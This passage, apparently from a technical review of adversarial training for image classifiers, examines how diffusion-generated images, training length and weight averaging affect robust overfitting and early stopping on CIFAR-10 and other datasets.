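| 5 million | 395 | 64.88 | 64.88 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 million | 396 | 65.03 | 64.96 | 64.19 | 64.28 | −0.09 |
| 20 million | 399 | 65.21 | 65.13 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35 | 65.23 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

Without generated images, the network lost nine points after epoch 91, despite weight averaging and label smoothing. Doubling the training set with 50,000 generated images removed only about a quarter of the drop. The drop shrank most between 100,000 and 200,000 images, from 5.43 points to 0.80.

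Each row is a single run, so small differences mean little. When Wang and colleagues repeated the million-image run five times, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.12 points. From 500,000 images upward, all the AutoAttack drops are about that size, and some are negative. The PGD-40 drops at those amounts are at most 0.17 points. They aren't evidence of a decline either, because the highest of 400 noisy measurements will usually be a little above the last one. At 200,000 images, the drop was 0.80 points under AutoAttack and 1.37 under PGD-40, which is probably more than noise. The threshold for this setup therefore lies somewhere between 200,000 and 500,000 images, but Wang and colleagues tested no amounts in that range.

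A moderate amount of generated data does not remove the need for early stopping. With 100,000 generated images, the final network had 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly worse than the 54.37% from early stopping with no generated images. With 200,000, the final network reached 59.11%, higher than the best checkpoint from any smaller set.

Robust accuracy at the last epoch was 17.5 points higher with 500,000 generated images than with none. Removing the decline accounted for 9.1 points and a higher peak for the other 8.4, so the images do more than preserve the accuracy that early stopping would have saved. The peak also moved steadily later, from epoch 91 to epoch 395, which would happen if the images only postponed the decline.

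Beyond 500,000 images there was no drop left to remove, but best accuracy kept rising slowly, gaining 1.77 points with a hundred times as many images. The largest gain in that range, 0.70 points between one million and five million images, coincides with the switch from filtered to unfiltered images.

By this point the generated images worked nearly as well as real ones. With the same architecture, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.05% using 500,000 photographs, compared with 62.76% for 500,000 EDM images. The two groups used slightly different attacks and numbers of epochs, so the 0.3-point difference is too small to interpret.

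### The gap that remains

Wang and colleagues also plotted robust accuracy on training images. Without generated data, the training loss approached zero, and they estimated the final gap between training and test robust accuracy at nearly 60 points. The estimate must be loose, because final test accuracy under PGD-40 was 46.47%, and even perfect accuracy on the training images would make the gap only 53.5 points.

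Adding generated images narrowed the robust generalization gap by lowering training accuracy and raising test accuracy, but the gap stopped narrowing at about 500,000 images. By about the same point, the best-to-last drop had reached zero, while some of the gap remained.

Wang and colleagues take the lower training accuracy as a sign that EDM produces some images that are hard to classify robustly, and they think these images help the network. A simpler possible explanation is that, in a run of fixed length, the network sees each image in a larger set fewer times and has less opportunity to memorize it. Training accuracy would then fall even if the new images were no harder than the old ones.

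### Is the network too small to use more images?

Wang and colleagues expected the plateau after 500,000 images and attributed it to the WRN-28-10 being too small to use all the data. They therefore switched to the much larger WRN-70-16 for their best results. With a million images and 400 epochs, it reached 65.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.19 points more than the WRN-28-10.

This comparison only weakly supports their explanation, because the larger network is also better without generated data. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, it led by 2.73 points with CIFAR-10 alone and by 2.85 points with a million DDPM images. If limited capacity were keeping the smaller network from using the extra images, adding them should have widened the lead noticeably.

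The length of the runs is another possible explanation. A 400-epoch run draws only 14 million generated images, so sets of 20 million and 50 million are almost interchangeable whatever the network's size. The same WRN-28-10 had not run out of capacity at 400 epochs, since it later rose from 64.53% to 67.17% with 50 million images, 1,600 epochs and a larger batch size.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the WRN-70-16 was too large for the amount of training it received. They used Wang and colleagues' recipe to train networks of many sizes and fitted equations that predict robustness from network size and amount of data. The equations predicted that a smaller network trained on more images would be more robust for the same compute. A Wide ResNet with 79 million parameters, less than a third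 as many as the WRN-70-16, then reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' best WRN-70-16.

Capacity may still matter on harder datasets. When Gowal and colleagues added five million DDPM images to ImageNet and trained for 200 epochs, a ResNet-152 gained 0.86 points of robust accuracy, but the smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.18.

### Does image quality affect the decline, or only the level?

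Better images produce more robust classifiers. Wang and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps in class-conditional EDM, generated a million images at each setting, and trained a WRN-28-10 on each set.

| Sampling steps | FID | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25 |
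| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 |

Almost all the improvement came between five and ten steps. After 20 steps, FID and robust accuracy both got slightly worse, although the differences are close to the noise between runs. Even the poor images from five steps raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points over early stopping on CIFAR-10 alone.

These figures describe one checkpoint per run. The five-step network might have peaked early and then declined, or it might have improved slowly until the end without getting very robust. Early stopping would hide the difference, so the experiment shows that image quality affects the level of robustness but doesn't show how it affects overfitting.

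The comparison of BigGAN, VDVAE and DDPM tracked accuracy throughout training, and the choice of generator affected the decline. But those generators differ in more than FID. Each pair in the table below consists of a diffusion model and another kind of generator with a similar FID score. The non-diffusion results come from Rebuffi and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues, and the diffusion results come from Wang and colleagues. All used a million images, a WRN-28-10 and labels from an ordinary classifier.

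| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VDVAE | 36.88 | 55.51 |
| Unconditional EDM, 5 steps | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| BigGAN | 11.07 | 55.99 |
| Earlier diffusion model, simple sampler | 10.06 | 60.53 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| Unconditional EDM, 10 steps | 2.64 | 61.92 |

The diffusion images gave a more robust classifier in every pair, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. The training recipes differed, but both groups started from almost the same accuracy without generated data (54.44% and 54.37%), so the recipes are unlikely to explain differences this large. Diffusion images seem to have an advantage that FID does not capture. Greater diversity is a plausible explanation given the nearest-neighbor results, but nobody ran that test on the EDM images compared here.

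Bartoldson and colleagues studied quality more systematically. They made seven sets of images with FID scores from 35.54 to 1.65, using EDM with five different numbers of steps and two newer generators. They then trained Wide ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, using only generated images and showing the network almost every image just once. A simple formula fitted most of the results but failed on the worst images, so they tried one with a separate term for quality:

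$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \cdot \text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on the test set, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $E'$ is a minimum loss that depends on FID, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. With good images, the FID term inside the brackets is small, so raising $D$ keeps lowering the loss. With poor images, that term soon outweighs $B/D$ as $D$ grows, and more images barely lower the loss.

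Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as overfitting that happens sooner on lower-quality data. It differs somewhat from the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found, because the networks almost never saw an image twice and so had little chance to memorize individual examples. The formula also can't represent a drop from the best checkpoint to the last, since its loss can level off as $D$ grows but can never rise. The result still suggests that poor images stop being useful early, even in unlimited supply.

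More recently, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) suggest in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that image quality may not be the most essential reason that diffusion images help. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a network trained with generated images packs the information it needs for classification into slightly fewer dimensions. It needed 11 principal components to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They offer their suggestion about quality as a direction for future work and did not test it by varying quality. A direct test of how quality affects the decline would take little compute by the standards of this research. It would repeat the run with a million five-step EDM images and report both best and last accuracy.

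### Other datasets and other groups

The threshold of 200,000 to 500,000 images comes from one series of runs with one network on one dataset. Studies on other datasets mostly report a single accuracy for each network, which is enough to confirm that generated images improve robustness but not to determine how many are needed to stop the decline.

The table compares robust accuracy with and without generated images, under AutoAttack or a closely related set of attacks. The perturbation limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

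| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Without (%) | With (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 28.75 | 31.23 | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 56.83 | 60.90 | Gowal and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 21.56 | 23.40 | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5 million, DDPM | 44.44 | 45.30 | Gowal and colleagues |
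| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 4 million, LightningDiT | 51.62 | 54.88 | Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million, LightningDiT | 49.40 | 54.34 | Huang and colleagues |

Generated images helped in every row. Huang and colleagues report ImageNet gains several times larger than the earlier one, but they also used a newer diffusion model, LightningDiT, and started from networks pretrained on a large collection of other images. Their networks without generated images had the same pretraining, so the comparison within each row is fair, but these runs do use outside data.

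On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy further by replacing DDPM with EDM, reaching 35.65% with a million generated images. With 50 million images and four times as many epochs, they reached 38.83%. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the number of generated images needed to stop the decline could well be different.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a harder version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Its diffusion model, trained on this unbalanced set, had an FID of 6.92, much worse than EDM's score on the full dataset. A million of its images still made a ResNet-18 significantly more robust. Since the generated set contained 100,000 images of each class, part of the benefit may have come from balancing the classes.

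In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results independently, with mixed success. They wrote their own training code and trained 320 networks, some of them with the million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues had released. The use of generated images was among the best predictors of a network's accuracy under AutoAttack. But their WRN-70-16 reached only 59.92%, compared with the 63.58% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for the same architecture and number of images. They checked their code and settings repeatedly but could not close the gap. One known difference is that they used the GELU activation function, while Gowal and colleagues used SiLU. They also stopped every run early, so their results are evidence that generated images improve robustness but don't show whether the images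 stop the decline.

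## Can training run long without early stopping?

Training can run for at least 2,400 epochs without early stopping when it uses 20 million generated images. In the longest run for which Wang and colleagues measured both checkpoints, the last one was 0.01 points less robust than the one early stopping would have picked.

### Runs of up to 2,400 epochs

The runs that varied the number of images all lasted 400 epochs. In a second series, Wang and colleagues varied the number of epochs. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,048 images, either without generated data or with 20 million EDM images at an original-to-generated ratio of 0.2.

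In the table, the "chosen" epoch is the one with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on the 1,024 validation images. All accuracies shown are percentages of test images. A positive change means the last epoch was more robust than the chosen one, so the best-to-last drop is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Generated images | Epochs | Chosen epoch | AutoAttack, chosen | AutoAttack, last | AutoAttack change | PGD-40 change |
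| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57 | 44.89 | −9.68 | −9.02 |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13 | 44.58 | −8.55 | −8.11 |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69 | 63.84 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66 | 65.63 | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.31 | 66.60 | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14 | 67.10 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 1,978 | 67.22 | 67.17 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
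| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31 | 67.30 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

(The paper prints the AutoAttack change at 800 epochs as +0.03. Going from 65.66% to 65.63% is a fall, so the sign is corrected here.)

Without generated data, doubling training to 800 epochs slightly reduced robust accuracy, by 0.31 points at the last epoch and 1.44 points at the chosen checkpoint. The drop from the chosen checkpoint to the last epoch was smaller at 800 epochs only because the chosen checkpoint was less robust.

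The peak moved only from epoch 86 to epoch 88, although the longer schedule lowers the learning rate half as fast. In the earlier 400-epoch run with batches of 512, the peak came at epoch 91. That run had made about 8,900 weight updates by then, compared with about 2,100 for the run that peaked at epoch 86. So the start of the decline seems to depend more on how many times the network has trained on each image than on the learning rate or the number of updates. However, each of the three settings was run only once, and the validation set is small.

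With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy at the last epoch kept rising as the runs got longer, from 63.84% to 67.30%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 91.45% to 92.54%. The 2,400-epoch run used each original image about 480 times, more than five times as often as the run without generated data had when its robust accuracy peaked.

Most of the gain came early. Successive blocks of 400 extra epochs added 1.79, 0.97, 0.50, 0.07 and 0.13 points, so the curve is close to flat after 1,600 epochs. The last 800 epochs took about 46 hours on four A100 GPUs and added 0.20 points under AutoAttack. They added 0.41 points under PGD-40, so the network was probably still improving a little.

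Each row is a separate run with its own learning rate schedule, so the rows are not points along one curve. The batch size and number of images stayed the same, so the gain comes from longer training. Longer runs also benefit more from additional images. Under AutoAttack, accuracy with 20 million images was 0.2 points higher than with five million at 400 epochs, and 0.8 points higher at 1,600 epochs (67.14% versus 66.34%).

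Generated images may not be necessary for long training when the original dataset is already large. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs, for 100 and for 200 epochs. With the longer training, robust accuracy rose from 40.04% to 44.44% without generated data and from 42.31% to 45.30% with five million DDPM images. They used early stopping, so these results don't show whether accuracy fell after the peak, but doubling the training length raised the peak in both cases.

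### Does a better last epoch mean underfitting?

Wang and colleagues interpret the positive changes in their shorter runs as "robust underfitting", reasoning that if the last checkpoint beats an earlier one, the network was still improving when training ended. But the positive AutoAttack changes they report are only 0.03, 0.15 and 0.29 points, and the 0.03 is the sign error.

A change of 0.15 points is unremarkable compared with the spread between repeated runs. Five runs with a million images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. Gowal and colleagues trained every setting twice and report an average difference of 0.12 points between the two networks. The spread between runs is only a rough guide, because two checkpoints from one run share most of their training and should differ less than two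 separate runs do.

The choice of checkpoint adds noise of its own. With accuracy near 65%, the standard error on 1,024 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{1024}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Much of this error cancels when two checkpoints are tested on the same images. But each validation image counts for 0.1 points, and one or two images could decide the choice between epoch 1,154 and epoch 1,200. Where the curve is flat, the chosen epoch is close to arbitrary, and the last epoch should beat it about half the time.

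The change of +0.29 points is harder to dismiss. The last checkpoint got 29 more of the 10,000 test images right under attack. If the two checkpoints are equally robust and exactly one of them is right on $D$ of the images, the net difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D}$, so 29 images would exceed two standard deviations only if $D$ were below about 210. Wang and colleagues don't report $D$. This is also the largest of six changes, which makes a somewhat unusual value less surprising.

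Underfitting doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the largest change should be in the shortest run but is in the 1,200-epoch run. The PGD-40 results fit underfitting slightly better, with positive changes in the three shorter runs and slightly negative ones in the three longer runs. However, in the six earlier 400-epoch runs with at least 500,000 generated images, the AutoAttack changes averaged only 0.02 points. One of those runs also used 20 million images, though with smaller batches and a different ratio, and its change was negative.

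The conclusion that 400 epochs are too few is still correct, because last-epoch accuracy rises by 3.46 points between the shortest and longest runs, far more than the noise. Comparing late checkpoints within one run is a poor way to detect undertraining, because a cosine schedule shrinks the weight updates almost to nothing by the end. At epoch 370 of 400, a plain cosine schedule has cut the learning rate to about 1.4% of its starting value, so accuracy can level off simply because the weights have nearly stopped moving.

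### Why early stopping is still the default

Wang and colleagues used early stopping in all their experiments, calling it a "default trick". They say they kept it to be consistent with earlier work, and because it helps on the original dataset and makes little difference when there is plenty of generated data.

Running PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images after each epoch of 50,000 training images adds only about 6% to the compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one training step with TRADES and PGD-10 takes as much compute per image as 27 forward passes through the network. By the same accounting, PGD-40 takes about 81 forward passes per image. Holding out the validation images also shrinks the CIFAR-10 training set by about 2%.

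Early stopping also keeps comparisons fair. In the 400-epoch runs above, the gain from generated images is 9.1 points at the epochs chosen by early stopping but 19 points at the last epoch, because the baseline has overfitted by then.

Gowal and colleagues wrote that early stopping "is not necessary" with their cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate from 0.4 to zero by the end of training. They gave no figures to support this, and used early stopping only for consistency with earlier work. The claim can't be true of cosine schedules in general. Wang and colleagues also used a cosine schedule, with the same rate of weight averaging, and their networks lost between 8.6 and 9.7 points without generated data. Rice and colleagues had already seen robust error start to rise under cosine decay in 2020.

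The remark may well be true of the runs that Gowal and colleagues cared about most, which used a million or more DDPM images. If so, the images rather than the schedule made early stopping unnecessary. A reader who trusted the schedule and dropped early stopping when training on CIFAR-10 alone would probably get a much weaker network.

### Longer recipes since 2024

Training runs have since become several times longer, but the published evidence about what happens during them has not grown to match. The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results. ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 are vision transformers that use 2×2-pixel patches and have 85 million and 302 million parameters, respectively.

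| Network | Source | Epochs | Generated images | AutoAttack (%) | Checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-70-16 | Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | 50 million | 70.69 | Best on validation images |
| WRN-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 10,000 | 300 million | 73.71 | Not stated |
| ViT-B/2 | Wu and colleagues | 2,000 | 50 million | 71.31 | Last |
| ViT-B/2 | Wu and colleagues | 6,000 | 50 million | 72.52 | Last |
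| ViT-L/2 | Wu and colleagues | 2,000 | 50 million | 72.17 | Last |
| ViT-L/2 | Wu and colleagues | 10,000 | 50 million | 74.97 | Last |
| ViT-B/2 with an added loss | Huang and colleagues | 2,000 | 50 million | 72.03 | Not stated |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million image draws, or 10,000 epochs. One draw in eight came from CIFAR-10, so each original image appeared about 1,250 times. They don't say whether the 73.71% is from the last checkpoint or a selected one. The code released with the paper, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), extends Wang and colleagues' code, so it may use their method of choosing checkpoints.

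The published learning curves cover only the networks behind the scaling formulas, which saw almost every image just once and so had little chance to overfit. The curves also show the TRADES loss, not robust accuracy, and no table gives the best and last robust accuracy. A separate run used 300 million generated images once each, with no CIFAR-10 images, and reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

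Wu, Song and colleagues made the clearest break with early stopping in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They largely followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues and used the same 50 million EDM images, but replaced the optimizer with Lion, which suits transformers better. To simplify the process, they held out no validation images and took all their own results from the last epoch's checkpoint.

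They also reran the 2,400-epoch WRN-28-10 recipe with Lion and got 67.42% under AutoAttack, close to the 67.30% that Wang and colleagues measured at their last epoch. This suggests that a second group can train this network to the end without losing robustness.

Wu and colleagues published no learning curves or best-checkpoint results for the transformers, so the ViT-L/2 could have peaked above its final 74.97% and then declined. (A second table gives 74.94% for the best network.) But longer runs finished higher for both transformers, by 1.21 points for the ViT-B/2 and 2.80 for the ViT-L/2, whereas the longer WRN-28-10 run without generated data finished lower. Any decline within the transformer runs was therefore too small to cancel the benefit of the extra training. The transformers also kept gaining well past 1,600 epochs, where the WRN-28-10 had nearly leveled off, so that plateau is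 not a general limit on useful training time.

In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 alone for 1,000 epochs, and its last checkpoint had 56.85% robust accuracy under PGD-40. The WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues ended at 45.75% after 800 epochs. The transformer may overfit less, perhaps because Wu and colleagues used much stronger weight decay and label smoothing, or its accuracy may have fallen from a higher peak. A learning curve would show which of these happened. Generated images still improved robust accuracy substantially, to 73.52% for the same network when they made up 80% of each batch.

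Even if training doesn't overfit, giving up the validation set can bias the reported accuracy, because hyperparameters may then be chosen on the test set. Wu and colleagues compared five values of the TRADES weight β by their AutoAttack accuracy on the test set and used the best one, 3, for CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 70.69% to 71.31%, so choosing β this way probably inflated the 71.31% by a few tenths of a point at most.

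Huang and colleagues use that 71.31% as their baseline. They add a loss that pulls the classifier's internal features toward those of the diffusion model, which raised the ViT-B/2 to 72.03%, averaged over three runs. With the same loss, a WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs on 20 million images reached 67.86%. They give one average per setting and don't say which checkpoint it describes. The standard deviation across three runs was only 0.03 points for the WRN-28-10 and 0.18 for the ViT-B/2, so reporting best and last accuracy for both would show whether either network declines by more than a few tenths of a point.

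## What does weight averaging add?

Weight averaging makes adversarially trained networks somewhat more robust, but it does not stop robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights in all their runs, so their flat learning curves come from averaged weights. The averaging could in principle have hidden a decline in the unaveraged network.

### How the average works

The training program keeps a second copy of the weights. After every training step, it moves this copy a little toward the network's current weights $\theta$:

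$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The copy $\theta'$ is an exponential moving average of $\theta$ with a decay rate $\tau$ slightly below 1. Tests use $\theta'$, but training always continues from $\theta$, so averaging has no effect on how the network trains.

Weights from $k$ steps ago count $\tau^k$ times as much as the current ones. Their influence has halved when $\tau^k = 1/2$, so the half-life in steps is

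$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln \tau}$$

A checkpoint's contribution to the average halves in about 138 steps at τ = 0.995 and 693 steps at τ = 0.999. An epoch of 50,000 images takes about 98 steps with batches of 512 and 24 with batches of 2,048, so the same decay rate averages over more epochs when the batches are larger.

| Decay rate τ | Half-life in steps | In epochs, batches of 512 | In epochs, batches of 1,024 | In epochs, batches of 2,048 |
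| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9925 | 92 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 28.4 |

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues adjusted the decay rate τ for batch size. They set τ = 0.995 per 1,024 images and used √0.995 for batches of 512, which keeps the half-life at 2.8 epochs. Wang and colleagues report a single rate of 0.995, so their weight average had a half-life of 1.4 epochs in the runs that varied the number of images and 5.7 epochs in the longer runs with batches of 2,048.

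### Why averaging only softens the decline

In the 400-epoch run on CIFAR-10 alone with batches of 512, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 91, and training continued for another 309 epochs. That is about 218 half-lives of the weight average, so practically nothing of the best weights is left in the final average. About 99% of it comes from the last nine epochs. Batches of 2,048 make the half-life four times as long, but training still continued for 55 half-lives after the peak. Even with averaging, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 9.1 and 9.7 points in the two runs.

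A much larger τ would not solve the problem. For weights from epoch 91 and earlier to make up half of the average at epoch 400, the half-life would have to be 309 epochs. The formula would then also give the network's random initial weights about 41% of the total. Starting the average later or freezing it near the peak requires knowing where the peak is, which amounts to early stopping.

Over shorter periods, averaging does help. Gowal and colleagues found that the averaged weights held their higher robust accuracy for about 25 epochs. Without averaging, the most robust checkpoint comes shortly after the second learning rate cut and is easy to miss. If the run they plotted had an averaging half-life near the 2.8 epochs they later settled on, a 25-epoch plateau is too long to be explained by delay alone, so the average must also have been more robust than the individual checkpoints that went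 into it.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* compares averaged and unaveraged weights throughout training, using a WRN-28-10 attacked with PGD-40. With CIFAR-10 alone, averaging improved robust accuracy, but the accuracy of the averaged weights still fell after the learning rate cut as the average included more and more overfitted weights. Adding 500,000 photographs stopped this decline even without averaging, and averaging then raised robust accuracy further.

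Averaging works much better against catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in training with single-step attacks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the averaged weights stay robust throughout the collapse. Pan resets the network to these weights whenever validation robustness drops. Combined with a modified training method, this prevented the collapse in every run. The same reset would probably do little against robust overfitting, because the decline lasts hundreds of epochs and the averaged weights would have time to overfit too.

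### When does averaging help most?

Based on the results with and without the photographs, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* hypothesizes that weight averaging helps more when robust accuracy stays level from one checkpoint to the next. The reasoning is that averaging combines many checkpoints into one network, which should work best when all of them are strong. If the network is overfitting, each new checkpoint is weaker.

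The group tested this on CIFAR-10 without any extra images, by changing the data augmentation. The baseline used random shifts, which pad each image by four pixels on every side and crop it back to its original size at a random position. Without averaging, the baseline's robust accuracy fell immediately after the learning rate cut. With Mixup it did not fall, though its peak was clearly lower. Averaging reversed the order, as the averaged baseline slowly declined while the averaged Mixup network kept improving and finished higher. Rice and colleagues had found that Mixup barely improved on early stopping, but averaging seems to make it useful.

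CutMix gave the best result. Without averaging, its robust accuracy peaked at about the same level as the baseline's but then held steady. The averaged network improved throughout training and reached 57.50% under AutoAttack and a further targeted attack, compared with 54.44% for the averaged baseline. Cutout, which did not prevent robust overfitting, benefited less from averaging.

The table shows how much averaging added in each case. The figures come from that paper and its follow-up, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). All runs used a WRN-28-10 and early stopping, and those with averaging used τ = 0.999.

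| Augmentation | Decline without averaging? | Gain from averaging (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random shifts | Yes | 0.78 |
| Cutout | Yes | 2.05 |
| CutMix | No | 3.14 |
| Mixup | No | Up to 5.79 |
| None | Not reported | 7.47 |

The first four rows fit the hypothesis well, but the last row does not. A network trained on exactly the same 50,000 images in every epoch should overfit at least as badly as one trained on shifted copies of them, yet it gained the most from averaging, rising from 42.27% to 49.74%.

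The earlier experiment by Gowal and colleagues doesn't fit the hypothesis either. Averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone and only 0.73 with 500,000 extra photographs, whereas the hypothesis predicts a larger gain with the photographs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because robust accuracy varied by about a quarter of a point between runs and each gain is a difference between two such measurements.

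The decay rate, τ, also affects how augmentations compare. When Rebuffi and colleagues varied it, CutMix did best at 0.999, the highest value they tried, while random shifts did best at 0.9925. With batches of 512, these rates give half-lives of about seven epochs for CutMix, whose performance stays level across checkpoints, and about one epoch for random shifts.

The optimum at 0.9925 is expected if averaging over a longer period includes too many overfitted checkpoints. It also means that a fixed rate of 0.999 understates how much averaging can help with random shifts, and so exaggerates the contrast in the table.

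### Averaging as an ensemble

An ensemble, a group of networks that make a joint prediction, helps only if its members make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues looked for such differences among three snapshots from a single CutMix run without weight averaging. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. A majority vote would correct those errors, though it would lose the images that only one snapshot gets right. An attacker could also target the ensemble as a whole, so the count doesn't measure how much combining the snapshots would help.

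With random shifts, averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks gave 55.69%, compared with 54.44% for a single network. With CutMix, the pair reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one network alone. A single CutMix run with weight averaging reached 57.50% and needed half as much training as the pair.

Averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions, however. The two agree only if the network's output is linear in its weights across the region that the checkpoints cover:

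$$f_{\sum_i w_i \theta_i}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, f_{\theta_i}(x)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the checkpoints and $w_i$ their shares of the average. Rebuffi and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. This usually means that the output changes roughly linearly with small changes in the image, whereas the argument depends on linearity in the weights. The assumption is more plausible for checkpoints a few epochs apart at a low learning rate, because their weights are close together.

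Results from ordinary training provide some indirect support for the idea that averaging cancels mistakes peculiar to one set of weights. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. Averaging raised test accuracy from 78.1% to 86.4% and cut the disagreement between predictions from 23.3% to 7.5%. The same effect may also explain the large gain without augmentation, where the network probably memorizes individual images and picks up many such mistakes.

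### Flat minima and smaller steps

Chen and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2021. As Rebuffi and colleagues summarize it, averaging leads to a flatter adversarial loss landscape and therefore to a smaller robust generalization gap. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little. The weights that minimize the loss on training images differ slightly from those that minimize it on test images, and this mismatch reduces test accuracy much less in a flat minimum than in a sharp one. Training steps keep moving the weights from one side of the minimum to the other, and the average of those weights lies nearer the middle.

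The two explanations are compatible, and Gowal and colleagues mention both in the same sentence. The ensemble explanation emphasizes diversity among the checkpoints, while the flat-minimum explanation emphasizes where their average lies. None of the experiments above distinguishes between them, because a run whose checkpoints stay equally robust may also be moving around inside a flat minimum.

If averaging mainly cancels the back-and-forth movement of the weights, lowering the learning rate should have much of the same effect. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) tested this on image generators. Averaging improved them under a constant learning rate, but no more than cosine decay did. The result may not carry over to robust classifiers, but it is relevant to the work of Wang and colleagues, who used averaging and a cosine schedule together.

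### Could averaging have hidden a decline?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of images, the length of training, the batch size and several other settings, but used weight averaging in every run. The runs without generated data still declined by about nine points, so averaging alone cannot explain why the runs with generated data stayed flat. It could still have worked together with the generated images, for example by masking a small decline that the images did not prevent.

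The cosine schedule makes this unlikely. With τ = 0.995 and batches of 512, 99.9% of the final average comes from the last 14 epochs. In a 400-epoch run with a plain cosine schedule, the learning rate in those epochs is at most 0.3% of its starting value, so the roughly 1,400 steps in that period amount to less than two steps at the starting rate. In the 2,400-epoch run, they amount to less than one. The averaged and unaveraged weights must therefore be almost identical by the end of either run, and their robust accuracy must be almost identical too.

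Averaging could then hide a decline only if the unaveraged network had been more robust than the averaged one earlier in training. In published comparisons, the averaged weights were generally more robust, except for a dip just after an abrupt learning rate cut, when the average mixes very different weights. A cosine schedule has no such cut, so the best-to-last drop without averaging was probably no larger than the one Wang and colleagues measured.

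*Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes a similar pattern with a different remedy, training a network to agree with its own moving average. Soon after the first learning rate cut, the average was significantly more robust than the network, but the network gradually caught up. The robust generalization gap was almost the same for both, and much smaller than in plain adversarial training. The paper attributes the reduction in robust overfitting to the agreement term, and only a slight improvement in robust accuracy to averaging.

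Averaging may have affected when the peak occurred more than the size of the drop. Without generated data, the averaged network peaked at epoch 91 of 400, when a plain cosine schedule still has the learning rate at 88% of its starting value. Weights change a lot at that rate, so an unaveraged network might well have peaked later and lower. Wang and colleagues report peak epochs for the averaged network, so comparing them with peak epochs from unaveraged runs could be misleading.

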